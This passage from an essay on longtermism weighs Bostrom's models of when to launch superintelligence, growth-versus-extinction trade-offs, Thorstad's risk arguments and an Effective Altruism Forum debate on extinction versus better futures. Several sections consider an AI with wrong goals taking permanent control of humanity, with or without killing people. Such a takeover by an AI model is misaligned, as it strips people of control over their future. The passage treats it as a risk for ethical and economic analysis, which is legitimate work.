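With the pandemic risk included, even someone who cares enormously about the future needs a reduction of 0.03 points a year. That is about 25 times less than the present-focused requirement, rather than millions of times less. A longtermist who thinks the other dangers are much greater than Ord does, or that safety research is making little progress, could want AI sooner. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on similar grounds in 2020 that faster economic growth might improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the most dangerous period.

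### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations and asks when people alive today should want AI that far surpasses humans. He often concludes that they should want it soon. He compares launching such an AI to operating on a heart patient who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play are otherwise safe.

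His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true at any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

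The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. Bostrom's next model assumes a yearly death rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of a launch today is *p*, and safety work shrinks it at a continuous rate *r*. The best number of years to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

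or zero if the formula gives a negative number. At that point, one more year of safety work would save about as many lives as one more year of ordinary deaths would take.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
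| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety research makes slow but worthwhile progress. If the research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it moves very fast, the wait is short because the work is soon finished.

The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people actually face a small risk of death for decades and a large one in old age. With a 20% risk from launching that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait under the formula is eight months. Using the actual death rate of 0.75% raises it to about 11 years.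 A rate of 1%, which allows for some aging of today's population during the wait, gives almost nine. At a starting risk of 5%, the optimal choice in the model is still to launch at once. The correction therefore matters most for people who think the danger is serious but far from certain, and it gives them a reason to wait much longer without any appeal to future generations.

Bostrom also tests the effect of discounting later years of life by 3% a year. This usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of living for centuries. If the risk is 50% and doesn't fall over time, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If life after the launch is twice as good, the waits get shorter again. He also considers people who value an extra decade less when they already expect a very long life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their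 remaining years or killed them immediately, and someone with such preferences should wait somewhat longer.

The risk that remains at the launch is striking. With all three changes, a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the best plan for present people is to wait 8.4 years and then accept about a 21% chance that everyone dies. A longtermist would find this reckless. Take the eight-month case again, in which the launch goes ahead at a risk of 18.6%. Someone who valued the rest of the future at ten present generations, and accepted all of Bostrom's other inputs, would wait about 27 years, until the risk had fallen to roughly 1%. (This ignores other dangers during the wait.)

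A more elaborate version divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such an AI and a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the AI already exists and carries a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it is five years away and developers can speed up, the best policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it as fast as they can and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

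The policy depends on a burst of progress that nobody has observed, and on someone being able to pause. Bostrom writes that the leading company is only a few months ahead. A company that raced to build the AI might therefore have to release it before the 1.3-year pause was over, and people alive today would get the AI sooner but lose most of the safety benefit of pausing. Testing helps only if developers will act on bad results. In Bostrom's model, adding tests that a system can fail sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes delays it, but always makes the plan better on average.

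Present people's interests also differ. An 80-year-old or someone in great pain has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor speed, because they tend to have fewer years left and worse lives. The view that about 70 years is a full life would favor waiting, but he thinks it reflects the illnesses of old age more than any real limit on how much life is worth having.

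### What present people want

In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people care about their parents as well as their children, so concern for family can count both for and against delay. He accepted that people may want the world not to end, but said this belonged in a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because the wish for humanity to survive is one that living people have. A view that satisfies present people's preferences could therefore recommend a long delay in developing superintelligence without giving future people any weight of their own.

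The stronger people's wish for humanity to survive, the longer a delay it can justify. One participant argued that the wish is weak, because birth rates are falling, voters choose cheap fuel over a stable climate, and most people in the study by Schubert and colleagues didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. These views are compatible, since people may care enough about humanity's survival to find its end terrible, but not enough to give up a cure for their mother's Alzheimer's disease.

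The same critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had followed this reasoning. Each would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and one of them would probably have lost. The present-focused view can accept this consistently, since it would have given the people of 1800 no reason to protect anyone born in 1990. But the example shows how much the view permits, and most people who hear it will probably conclude that they give some weight to those who come after them.

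Häggström raises an objection that doesn't depend on how much anyone values the future. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The omission is clear in the surgery comparison, because a heart patient decides for himself, while a few companies or governments would decide for everybody. Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that we can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but a government that used it would still need to answer Häggström's objection.

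Bostrom also said he doesn't regard the present-focused view as the correct one. He offered the analysis as one part of a more complicated morality, perhaps as one party in a moral parliament. He wrote in his paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Faster economic growth is another reason to hurry. In a 2024 model, Jones supposes that advanced AI makes the economy grow much faster but carries the same risk of extinction each year. A planner who wants to maximize welfare chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off for good. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

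A simplified example shows why. Suppose life at today's income has a value of 3, on a scale where 1% more income adds 0.01. (This roughly matches a $10 million value of life in the United States.) If every doubling of income adds the same amount, making everyone ten times richer raises the value to 5.3, which is worth a risk of death of up to 43%. If instead the first doubling adds 0.5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, no amount of wealth can raise the value above 4, so nobody should accept a risk above 25% for it. Doubling the length of life raises the value to 6, which is worth a risk of up to 50% on either assumption.

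According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Jones's model supports great care with AI unless AI leads to discoveries that substantially lengthen life. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but doubts that it will cure aging should therefore be fairly cautious, even if they don't care about future generations at all.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model so that the economy can grow without advanced AI and people can pause its deployment to work on safety. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because they make the alternative to an immediate launch much better. People will tolerate more danger from AI if the alternative is permanent stagnation than if it is a safer AI in ten years.

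### MacAskill's warning and the argument over pace

MacAskill predicted this use of the present-focused argument in his 2022 comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He imagined non-longtermists who learn how important AI is, realize how wonderful it could be for themselves and their generation, judge the danger small by comparison, and decide that AI should come faster. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

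Bostrom's paper shows that the reasoning applies more widely than MacAskill feared, since on its assumptions the reasoning can hold even when the risk isn't small. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had the impression that people often defend AI research on such grounds. But this is weak evidence about what recruits do. Bostrom helped found the longtermist tradition, so he isn't an example of someone who joined because of the danger to himself. Nanda, who is closer to MacAskill's description, gave that danger as a reason to work on safety. To test the prediction, someone would have to follow people who joined for different reasons and compare what they later supported.

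Companies may be a bigger worry than recruits. Binder points out that people who value only their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques might fail to reduce existential risk. Suppose a company will launch its AI as soon as it thinks the risk is below 20%. If a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, the company will launch a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. A present-focused donor might be satisfied with this result, while a longtermist might wish the company had waited.

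The argument over pace became more prominent in 2026, with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Earlier that year, Häggström had criticized Amodei for insisting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that pushing ahead was the only option. Supporting a slower pace doesn't require longtermism if the delay is short. To save present lives on balance, a six-month delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.38 percentage points, which is about 1/27 of a 10% risk. In Bostrom's own model, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists.

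A ban that lasted for generations is much harder to justify by present lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. At a risk of 99%, Bostrom's basic model agrees that nobody should ever launch if safety research is making no progress. But if the risk falls by even 1% a year, the model recommends launching after 36 years. Someone who wants to wait for a century must therefore believe that progress is almost impossible, or else give weight to people who are not yet alive. (According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to want superintelligence eventually.)

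Many objections to a pause have little to do with whose lives count. Bostrom lists some: AI work might move to less careful countries or to the military, a pause that comes too early might discredit later ones, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerously powerful state. Computers would also keep improving during a pause, so progress might be more sudden when it ended. If these objections are right, a pause could increase the risk, and a longtermist would have even more reason to oppose it than someone focused on the present. People who disagree about the pace of AI development can therefore share the same values and disagree only about what a pause would do.

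### If AI takes control but people survive

The discussion above assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, but an AI could take permanent control and leave most people alive. Bostrom notes that his 97% limit applies to extinction. On his assumptions, the tolerable chance of an AI with the wrong goals might be as high as 100%, since such an AI might let people live and even cure them.

He also says the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the go/no-go model, an AI that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life each is then about as good as no AI. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain, even among people who care nothing for future generations, because people alive today care about who dies and who decides, as well as about average life expectancy.

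An AI takeover without mass death matters far more if the future counts. An AI that ruled forever would decide the fate of every later generation, and might use the Earth for something of no value to anyone. MacAskill's comment describes a related danger, in which developers succeed in controlling AI but somebody uses it to make bad values permanent. He thought a large part of the expected value of the future would be lost this way, and listed it among the things that a campaign based on the fear of dying would miss.

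Consider two projects that cost the same. The first lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, and the second lowers the chance of a bloodless AI takeover by 0.3 points. If we count only present deaths, the first project saves eight million lives in expectation and the second saves none. If the takeover would destroy all the value of later generations, the second project is better whenever F exceeds 0.5, so even modest concern for the future reverses the ranking. If life under AI rule would still be half as good for those generations, the second project is better only when F exceeds 2.

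Someone with an F of zero could also prefer the second project, but only if they counted the loss of freedom as a harm to people now alive. The takeover would have to reduce the value of each person's remaining life by more than a third. People who would rather die than live under a dictator might think it would, while others might accept an AI ruler that cured their diseases and left them alone.

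## Does accepting longtermism settle the case for existential-risk reduction?

Someone can give every future life full weight and still doubt that preventing extinction is the best use of a dollar. The future it protects may be bad, or it may be short because some other danger would soon end it. And if saving a child today also has effects that last as long as humanity does, preventing extinction has less of an advantage over other causes than it seems to.

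In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, grants his opponents that we should maximize expected value and that adding happy people makes the world better. He argues that the more dangerous they think the world is, the shorter the future they should expect, and the less value they should see in making this century safer.

### How the risk cancels out

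Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

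At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before:

- The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
- Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then have the same prospects as we have now, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
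- The project is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

On this calculation, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50, so each is worth half a century. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. Thorstad considers a project that removes a trillionth of the risk. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so the project is worth less than one year of one person's life.

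If we compare risk reductions of equal percentage points instead of equal fractions, reducing risk looks even less valuable in a dangerous world. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a year when it is 20%.

One century is small compared with the futures longtermists imagine, but it may still be enough to make reducing existential risk more cost-effective than bednets. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, a $400 billion package reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the risk stays at 17% per century, survival is worth 5.9 centuries, so the package saves about 24 billion years of life at $17 per year. Bednets cost about $92 per year of life. If the package reduces risk by only 0.1 points, it costs $85 per year, roughly the same as bednets. On Duffy's main values, it would be far less cost-effective than campaigns for hens. So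 Thorstad's model removes the astronomical numbers, but someone who counts all future people equally could still put existential risk ahead of global health.

His argument also doesn't affect the case based on present lives, as he acknowledges. If existential risk is high this century, reducing it is more valuable to people alive now because it prevents their deaths. But if the risk stays high, it also shortens the future that longtermists hope to save, which weakens their case.

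Thorstad also checks whether the result changes if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
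| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth would be roughly cubic if people spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts this will happen, since demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to start soon to make much difference. Growth does raise the value of reducing existential risk, but far more for someone who thinks the risk is low.

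Lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. If the risk started at 20% per century, a project that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by nine-tenths forever would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to think of anything we could do now that would have such an effect.

### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists who think existential risk is high usually expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has learned how to destroy itself but not how to avoid doing so. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time. Ord holds a similar view.

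Thorstad adds this to his model by assuming *N* dangerous centuries, including this one, followed by a permanent drop in the risk. If *S* is the value of a future that starts at the lower risk, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup>*S*

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and cannot exceed one century. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. This part can be enormous, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, because humanity has to survive all of those centuries. The next table again shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

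| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die first, whatever they do today, so they might as well enjoy the time they have. Longtermists need humanity to be like the first person, with existential risk falling at least a hundredfold, and preferably a thousandfold, within a few centuries.

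Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall inconclusive. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks it might acquire virtues such as unity and patience, as a person does in growing up. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how much safer it would make us. He tries to put a limit on what unity could achieve. A government that already represents 5% of the world's people would have at most 20 times as many to care about if it became a world government. That might make it 20 times more concerned about extinction, which is still much less than a thousandfold. (Only India and China are that large, so the limit is looser for every other country. It also says little about how far the risk would fall, since a world government could end arms races that no single country can stop.)

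Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk depends on consumption *C* and on spending on safety *H*, in the form

risk = δ*C*<sup>ε</sup>*H*<sup>−β</sup>

where the Greek letters are constants. If consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety work lowers it, a society that divides its resources in the best way eventually drives the risk toward zero. The risk might rise for some centuries first.

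Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but has two main objections. The danger from engineered pathogens and AI comes from advances in technology rather than from higher consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one toward it, which is why Ord opposes developing such systems now. Thorstad also doubts that governments will spend the best amount on safety, because each country would prefer others to pay. Growiec and Prettner find that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which is a further reason for doubt.

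Other writers hope that settling other planets will protect us. That would work well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but nobody will live there for many millennia.

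The most important argument, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote, is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example if a single authority used it to prevent every later catastrophe. Many people who think the risk this century is high think so because of AI, and they expect the matter to be settled one way or the other within decades, so for them the dangerous period could be shorter than a century. They still have to explain why the authority would keep the risk at a thousandth or less per century, and why anyone should want to live under such an authority.

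Longtermists also don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's simple model. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries instead of 0.1. Even a chance of one in 1,600 would roughly double the value of the work. Thorstad's criticisms justify doubt about the time of perils, but not enough to put its chance as low as one in 1,600. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

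According to the same reply, the risk may be far lower than pessimists believe, even if it never changes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected 1,000 years, and 0.01% gives it 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. But a longtermist who relies on this argument can no longer claim that the risk is high, so the case for reducing it loses much of its appeal to people who want to save their own lives.

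*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, raises a different problem by arguing that preventing a near-term extinction probably leads to a world only slightly better than extinction, and need not make a vast and flourishing future much more likely. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a single vaccine might save an otherwise healthy civilization. But a world that barely escapes an engineered pandemic is more likely than most to have careless laboratories and weak governments. Its prospects are probably worse than the average that Thorstad's formula assumes, so the formula may overstate the value of saving it.

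### When other losses are permanent too

In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), chapter 20 of *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden conclude that the longtermist argument for making extinction prevention the top priority assumes that the world's population would at least partly recover after a catastrophe that left survivors. They argue that, in standard population models, other kinds of work can also have lasting benefits, large enough to make that work at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

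A simple case shows why recovery matters. Suppose that every couple has exactly two children who survive to adulthood, whatever happens to everyone else. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity, every later generation will be half as large as it would have been. If a child dies of malaria, every later generation will have about one fewer person. Each death removes the same share of the future, so preventing extinction is worth more than saving one child only in proportion to the number of people it saves today.

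This would overturn the thresholds calculated earlier for F, the value of the future measured in present generations. With existential-risk work at $9,000 per present life and bednets at $4,500, the two were equal at F = 1, but only if bednets do nothing for later generations. If each saved child's descendants also count, both benefits grow by a factor of 1 + F. Bednets then do twice as much good per dollar whatever F is, and even a strong longtermist should buy them.

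The opposite assumption is that population always returns to the number that land and technology can support. Saving a child then adds nobody to distant generations, so preventing extinction again has a long-run advantage over saving a child. But other work can still have permanent effects. A project that permanently raised the number of people the Earth could support by 1% would make every later generation 1% larger. In the long run, that is worth about as much as lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

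The truth probably lies between these two cases. Europe's population did recover from the Black Death, though it took generations, and parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer of them. Both facts suggest that small losses fade. But if survivors had today's low birth rates, their numbers might not grow again for a long time. Alexandrie and Eden have therefore identified an assumption that longtermists need to defend, and the ranking of nuclear war depends on the same assumption. If half the deaths that bednets prevent would have left permanent gaps in the population and the other half none, even a very large F would only make the two options in the example equal.

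### A longer future or a better one?

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on a question that divides longtermists. Members voted on whether an extra person or dollar does more good by reducing "the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Toby Tremlett, the organizer, explained the choice of topic in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). Forum members had been using the word "longtermism" less, partly because of Alexander's argument that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. Tremlett worried that they would then stop discussing projects that neither common sense nor the fear of extinction gives a reason to support.

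A longtermist might prefer to improve the future than to make survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization will achieve a tenth of what it could. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while raising the achievement to a fifth would double it to 16%. MacAskill calls such efforts "better futures" work, and he developed the idea later that year in a series of essays under that name with the research group Forethought.

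How much a surviving future could be improved depends on what makes a future good. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion hosted by Tremlett, MacAskill described a paradise in which a large, free and very happy population lives around our sun for five billion years. Humanity could eventually reach about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, this paradise achieves less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of what is possible. On that view, it would be better to accept near-certain extinction for a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of filling every star system. MacAskill called this "wild" and thought it the worst problem for classical utilitarianism. If value instead has an upper limit, many surviving futures may be close to the best possible, in which case survival is most of what matters.

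MacAskill's main argument for working on better futures is that hardly anyone else will fund that work. Like Shulman and Thornley, he thinks Americans would be willing to pay a great deal to protect themselves from extinction. (This claim relies on the value of a statistical life, and Tremlett objected that agencies designed that measure for much smaller trade-offs.) MacAskill doesn't expect governments to spend the full amount, but he expects spending to rise as the dangers become obvious. By contrast, almost nobody wants to spend money now on deciding how people should use resources outside the solar system. Even fewer would pay to ensure that an AI that kills everyone goes on to do something worthwhile with the universe. No present-focused person has any reason to fund that last project, so the case for it depends almost entirely on longtermism.

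He admitted that better-futures work looks hard, but pointed out that work on AI takeover looked hopeless ten years earlier and now supports dozens of organizations. This is good evidence that people in a new field can find ways to use money, but much weaker evidence that their work succeeds, since people still disagree about whether AI safety research has reduced the danger.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen put the main objection to MacAskill in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, and if the time of perils is real, survival is permanent too once humanity has come through it. But values and institutions keep changing, so later generations would probably undo whatever improvements we made, unless a "lock-in" event fixed them permanently. MacAskill replied that a lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely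 or keep a ruler alive forever, and the first people to settle a star system might be able to defend it against anyone else. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

Anyone who wants to improve the far future therefore has to predict more than someone who wants to prevent extinction. They need to believe that some future event will permanently settle the outcome, that their work will still have an effect when it happens, and that the effect will be good. Present-focused people don't need these predictions when the same work has early benefits. They have no reason to write laws for other star systems, but they do have reason to oppose a dictatorship that would begin in 2040 and to care how people treat any conscious AI systems built in the next few decades.

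Tyler John, another participant, suggested that such projects are long-term attempts by people with a particular set of values to gain power, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. It is a fair warning about attempts to promote a favored ideology, but it applies less to keeping power divided so that later generations can make up their own minds.

### What the vote showed

The forum's closing post, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, shows the final vote as an image. Among the roughly 80 people who publicly explained their votes and showed their position on the scale, nearly twice as many disagreed with the statement as agreed, so most of this group leaned toward improving the future. However, people who comment may differ from those who only vote.

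Those who disagreed often said that literal extinction is unlikely, that few people work on the alternative, or that the future might contain more suffering than happiness. Those who agreed mostly said that they knew of no reliable way to improve the distant future. Some also felt uneasy about imposing today's values on it and preferred to leave such choices to wiser successors.

The result is hard to interpret because of how the statement defined extinction. "Our" meant all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so if conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives, this counted as survival. Permanent rule by an immortal dictator was also survival, so preventing it counted as improving the future. Some of the most prominent work on existential risk therefore fell under improving the future, which many people would have thought was the side opposed to that work. One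 commenter on Tremlett's announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, guessed that an AI takeover would kill nearly all humans only about a third of the time.

The symposium's participants also gave very different estimates of extinction risk. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for extinction this century at 1 to 5%, on the strict definition. Another participant thought extinction was much less than 1% likely. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put it at about 90% unless governments enforce a halt. He assumed that AI systems replacing us would have no moral value, so their survival wouldn't count. He thinks improving the future is pointless until people have stopped AI.

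In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum member argued that weighing extinction against other losses is a mistake, because few projects clearly address only one of them and because doing so publicly alienates people whose help the movement needs. The first point is largely right for AI safety. Another commenter compared it to avoiding a serious car crash, which protects you both from dying and from living with terrible injuries. But a vaccine against an engineered virus does little to prevent tyranny, and a treaty on the ownership of other planets does little to prevent a pandemic, so a funder considering both proposals has to choose between them.

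### If the future may be bad

Longtermists can agree that the future matters enormously but draw opposite conclusions about extinction, depending on whether they expect the future to be good or bad. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 of a good future. If survival is already nearly certain, making it one percentage point more likely is worth 0.004. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one is worth about 0.02, five times as much. So an optimist who takes the bad outcome seriously may prefer working to prevent it over working to prevent extinction.

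Many people think that suffering matters more than happiness of the same intensity. If the bad future counts three times as much as the good one, the expected value of survival becomes 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. Preventing extinction then makes the far future worse in expectation, even though a good future is still much more likely than a bad one. A strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, sees no value in survival itself, however happy people would be. But survivors might prevent suffering that would otherwise continue, among wild animals for example, so even this view doesn't settle whether preventing extinction is good.

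The futures that most worry such people are often called s-risks, short for "suffering risks". They include factory farming on many planets, and vast numbers of conscious programs that their owners create for work and treat as equipment. People could cause this suffering without wanting it, as most people who eat chicken do now. But a technologically advanced civilization might instead produce meat without animals and choose to build only happy machines. Nobody has good evidence about which kind of future is more likely, and a longtermist's support for preventing extinction can depend on which one they guess.

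One common reply is that survival has option value, because later generations can work out whether their future is good and change course if it isn't. Tremlett's reading list for the debate week included a post called "The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed", and that objection is a good one. In the worst futures, cruel or indifferent rulers would probably hold all the power, and they would be the people least likely to change course. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to preserve a civilization that is open to argument than to preserve civilization in whatever form it takes.

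Preventing one kind of disaster can also make another more likely. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), Simon Knutsson argues that we should therefore judge risks in relation to each other and to other uses of our effort. Giving one government unlimited surveillance powers, for example, might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent tyranny. In his ranking of futures, Greenblatt thought that if there are aliens who could make better use of the universe, it would be slightly worse for AI with the wrong goals to take over than for all life on Earth to die out. Someone who shares that view still has a strong longtermist reason to prevent an AI takeover, but the reason is not that it would end the human race.

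None of this commits anyone to wanting extinction, and people who fear a bad future usually try to improve it. That work also appeals to people with ordinary values, since hardly anyone wants a future full of suffering. People focused on the present can support some of it, such as laws against the cruelest farming or research on whether AI systems can suffer. The longtermist case for it also assumes that laws and habits adopted now will still influence how our successors treat trillions of animals or machines.

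### Institutions, growth and money in the bank

Some longtermists want governments to represent future people. Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, which have led some countries to take climate change more seriously. A present-focused voter could support these for better planning over the next 30 years. The benefit to people in the year 3000 is much less certain, because any later parliament can abolish a commissioner, and voters may reject a government that is far more patient than they are.

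Economic growth is easy to support on either view, as it makes people alive now richer, but its very long-run effects are less impressive. Thorstad calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries, which is absurd, so growth must slow down at some point. If we would eventually reach the same limit either way, growing faster now only gets us there a little sooner. A longtermist who wants faster growth has to show that it changes the long-run outcome, for instance by making the world safer or more democratic. The section on pandemics gave reasons to fear that it can also do the opposite.

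A strictly present-focused donor has less reason to save money for later than to choose any of the other alternatives. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, but by then everyone who could have benefited today is dead. A longtermist does not consider it a loss in itself that the money helps later people instead. Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction makes saving less attractive, because there may be nobody left to help. But a 17% risk over the century lowers the expected sum only to about $109 million.

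Smaller yearly losses do more damage. Suppose the fund has a 3% chance of failing each year, through theft, taxes or trustees who lose interest in its purpose. Suppose also the best opportunities get 2% more expensive each year as other donors take the cheap ones. Together with the risk of extinction, these losses mean the $131 million would achieve about as much as $720,000 would today. So a patient donor needs to estimate the yearly rates to within a percentage point or two, even though they depend partly on the honesty of trustees who haven't been born. Saving for a century is also the wrong response if the main danger is an AI that arrives in ten years.

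### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of longtermism that differ in scope. Minimal longtermism, the conclusion of the standard argument, is the view that in a small set of decisions, an extra dollar or hour spent now on a small set of risks does an extraordinary amount of good for the far future. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many ways to improve the far future, that these determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this will remain true for decades even if the world invests much more in them.

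In practice, minimal longtermism differs fairly little from a present-focused view. Both can justify pandemic defenses and AI safety research while these are cheap. Minimal longtermism adds a reason to fund them ahead of bednets, and to keep funding them for some time after saving present lives alone would no longer justify the cost. It also gives extinction more weight than other disasters, and supports a few projects, such as refuges, that do little for anyone now alive. It doesn't affect most other decisions, so a health ministry that accepted it could still build hospitals as usual.

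Expansive longtermism would change far more, including how to choose a career, what to teach in schools and how fast an economy should grow. The worry that longtermism demands too much of present people applies mainly to this version. This version also needs much better evidence. To justify working to prevent extinction, we need to know only that extinction would be permanent and that we can make it less likely. To choose a school curriculum for its effects in a thousand years, we would have to know which effects will persist.

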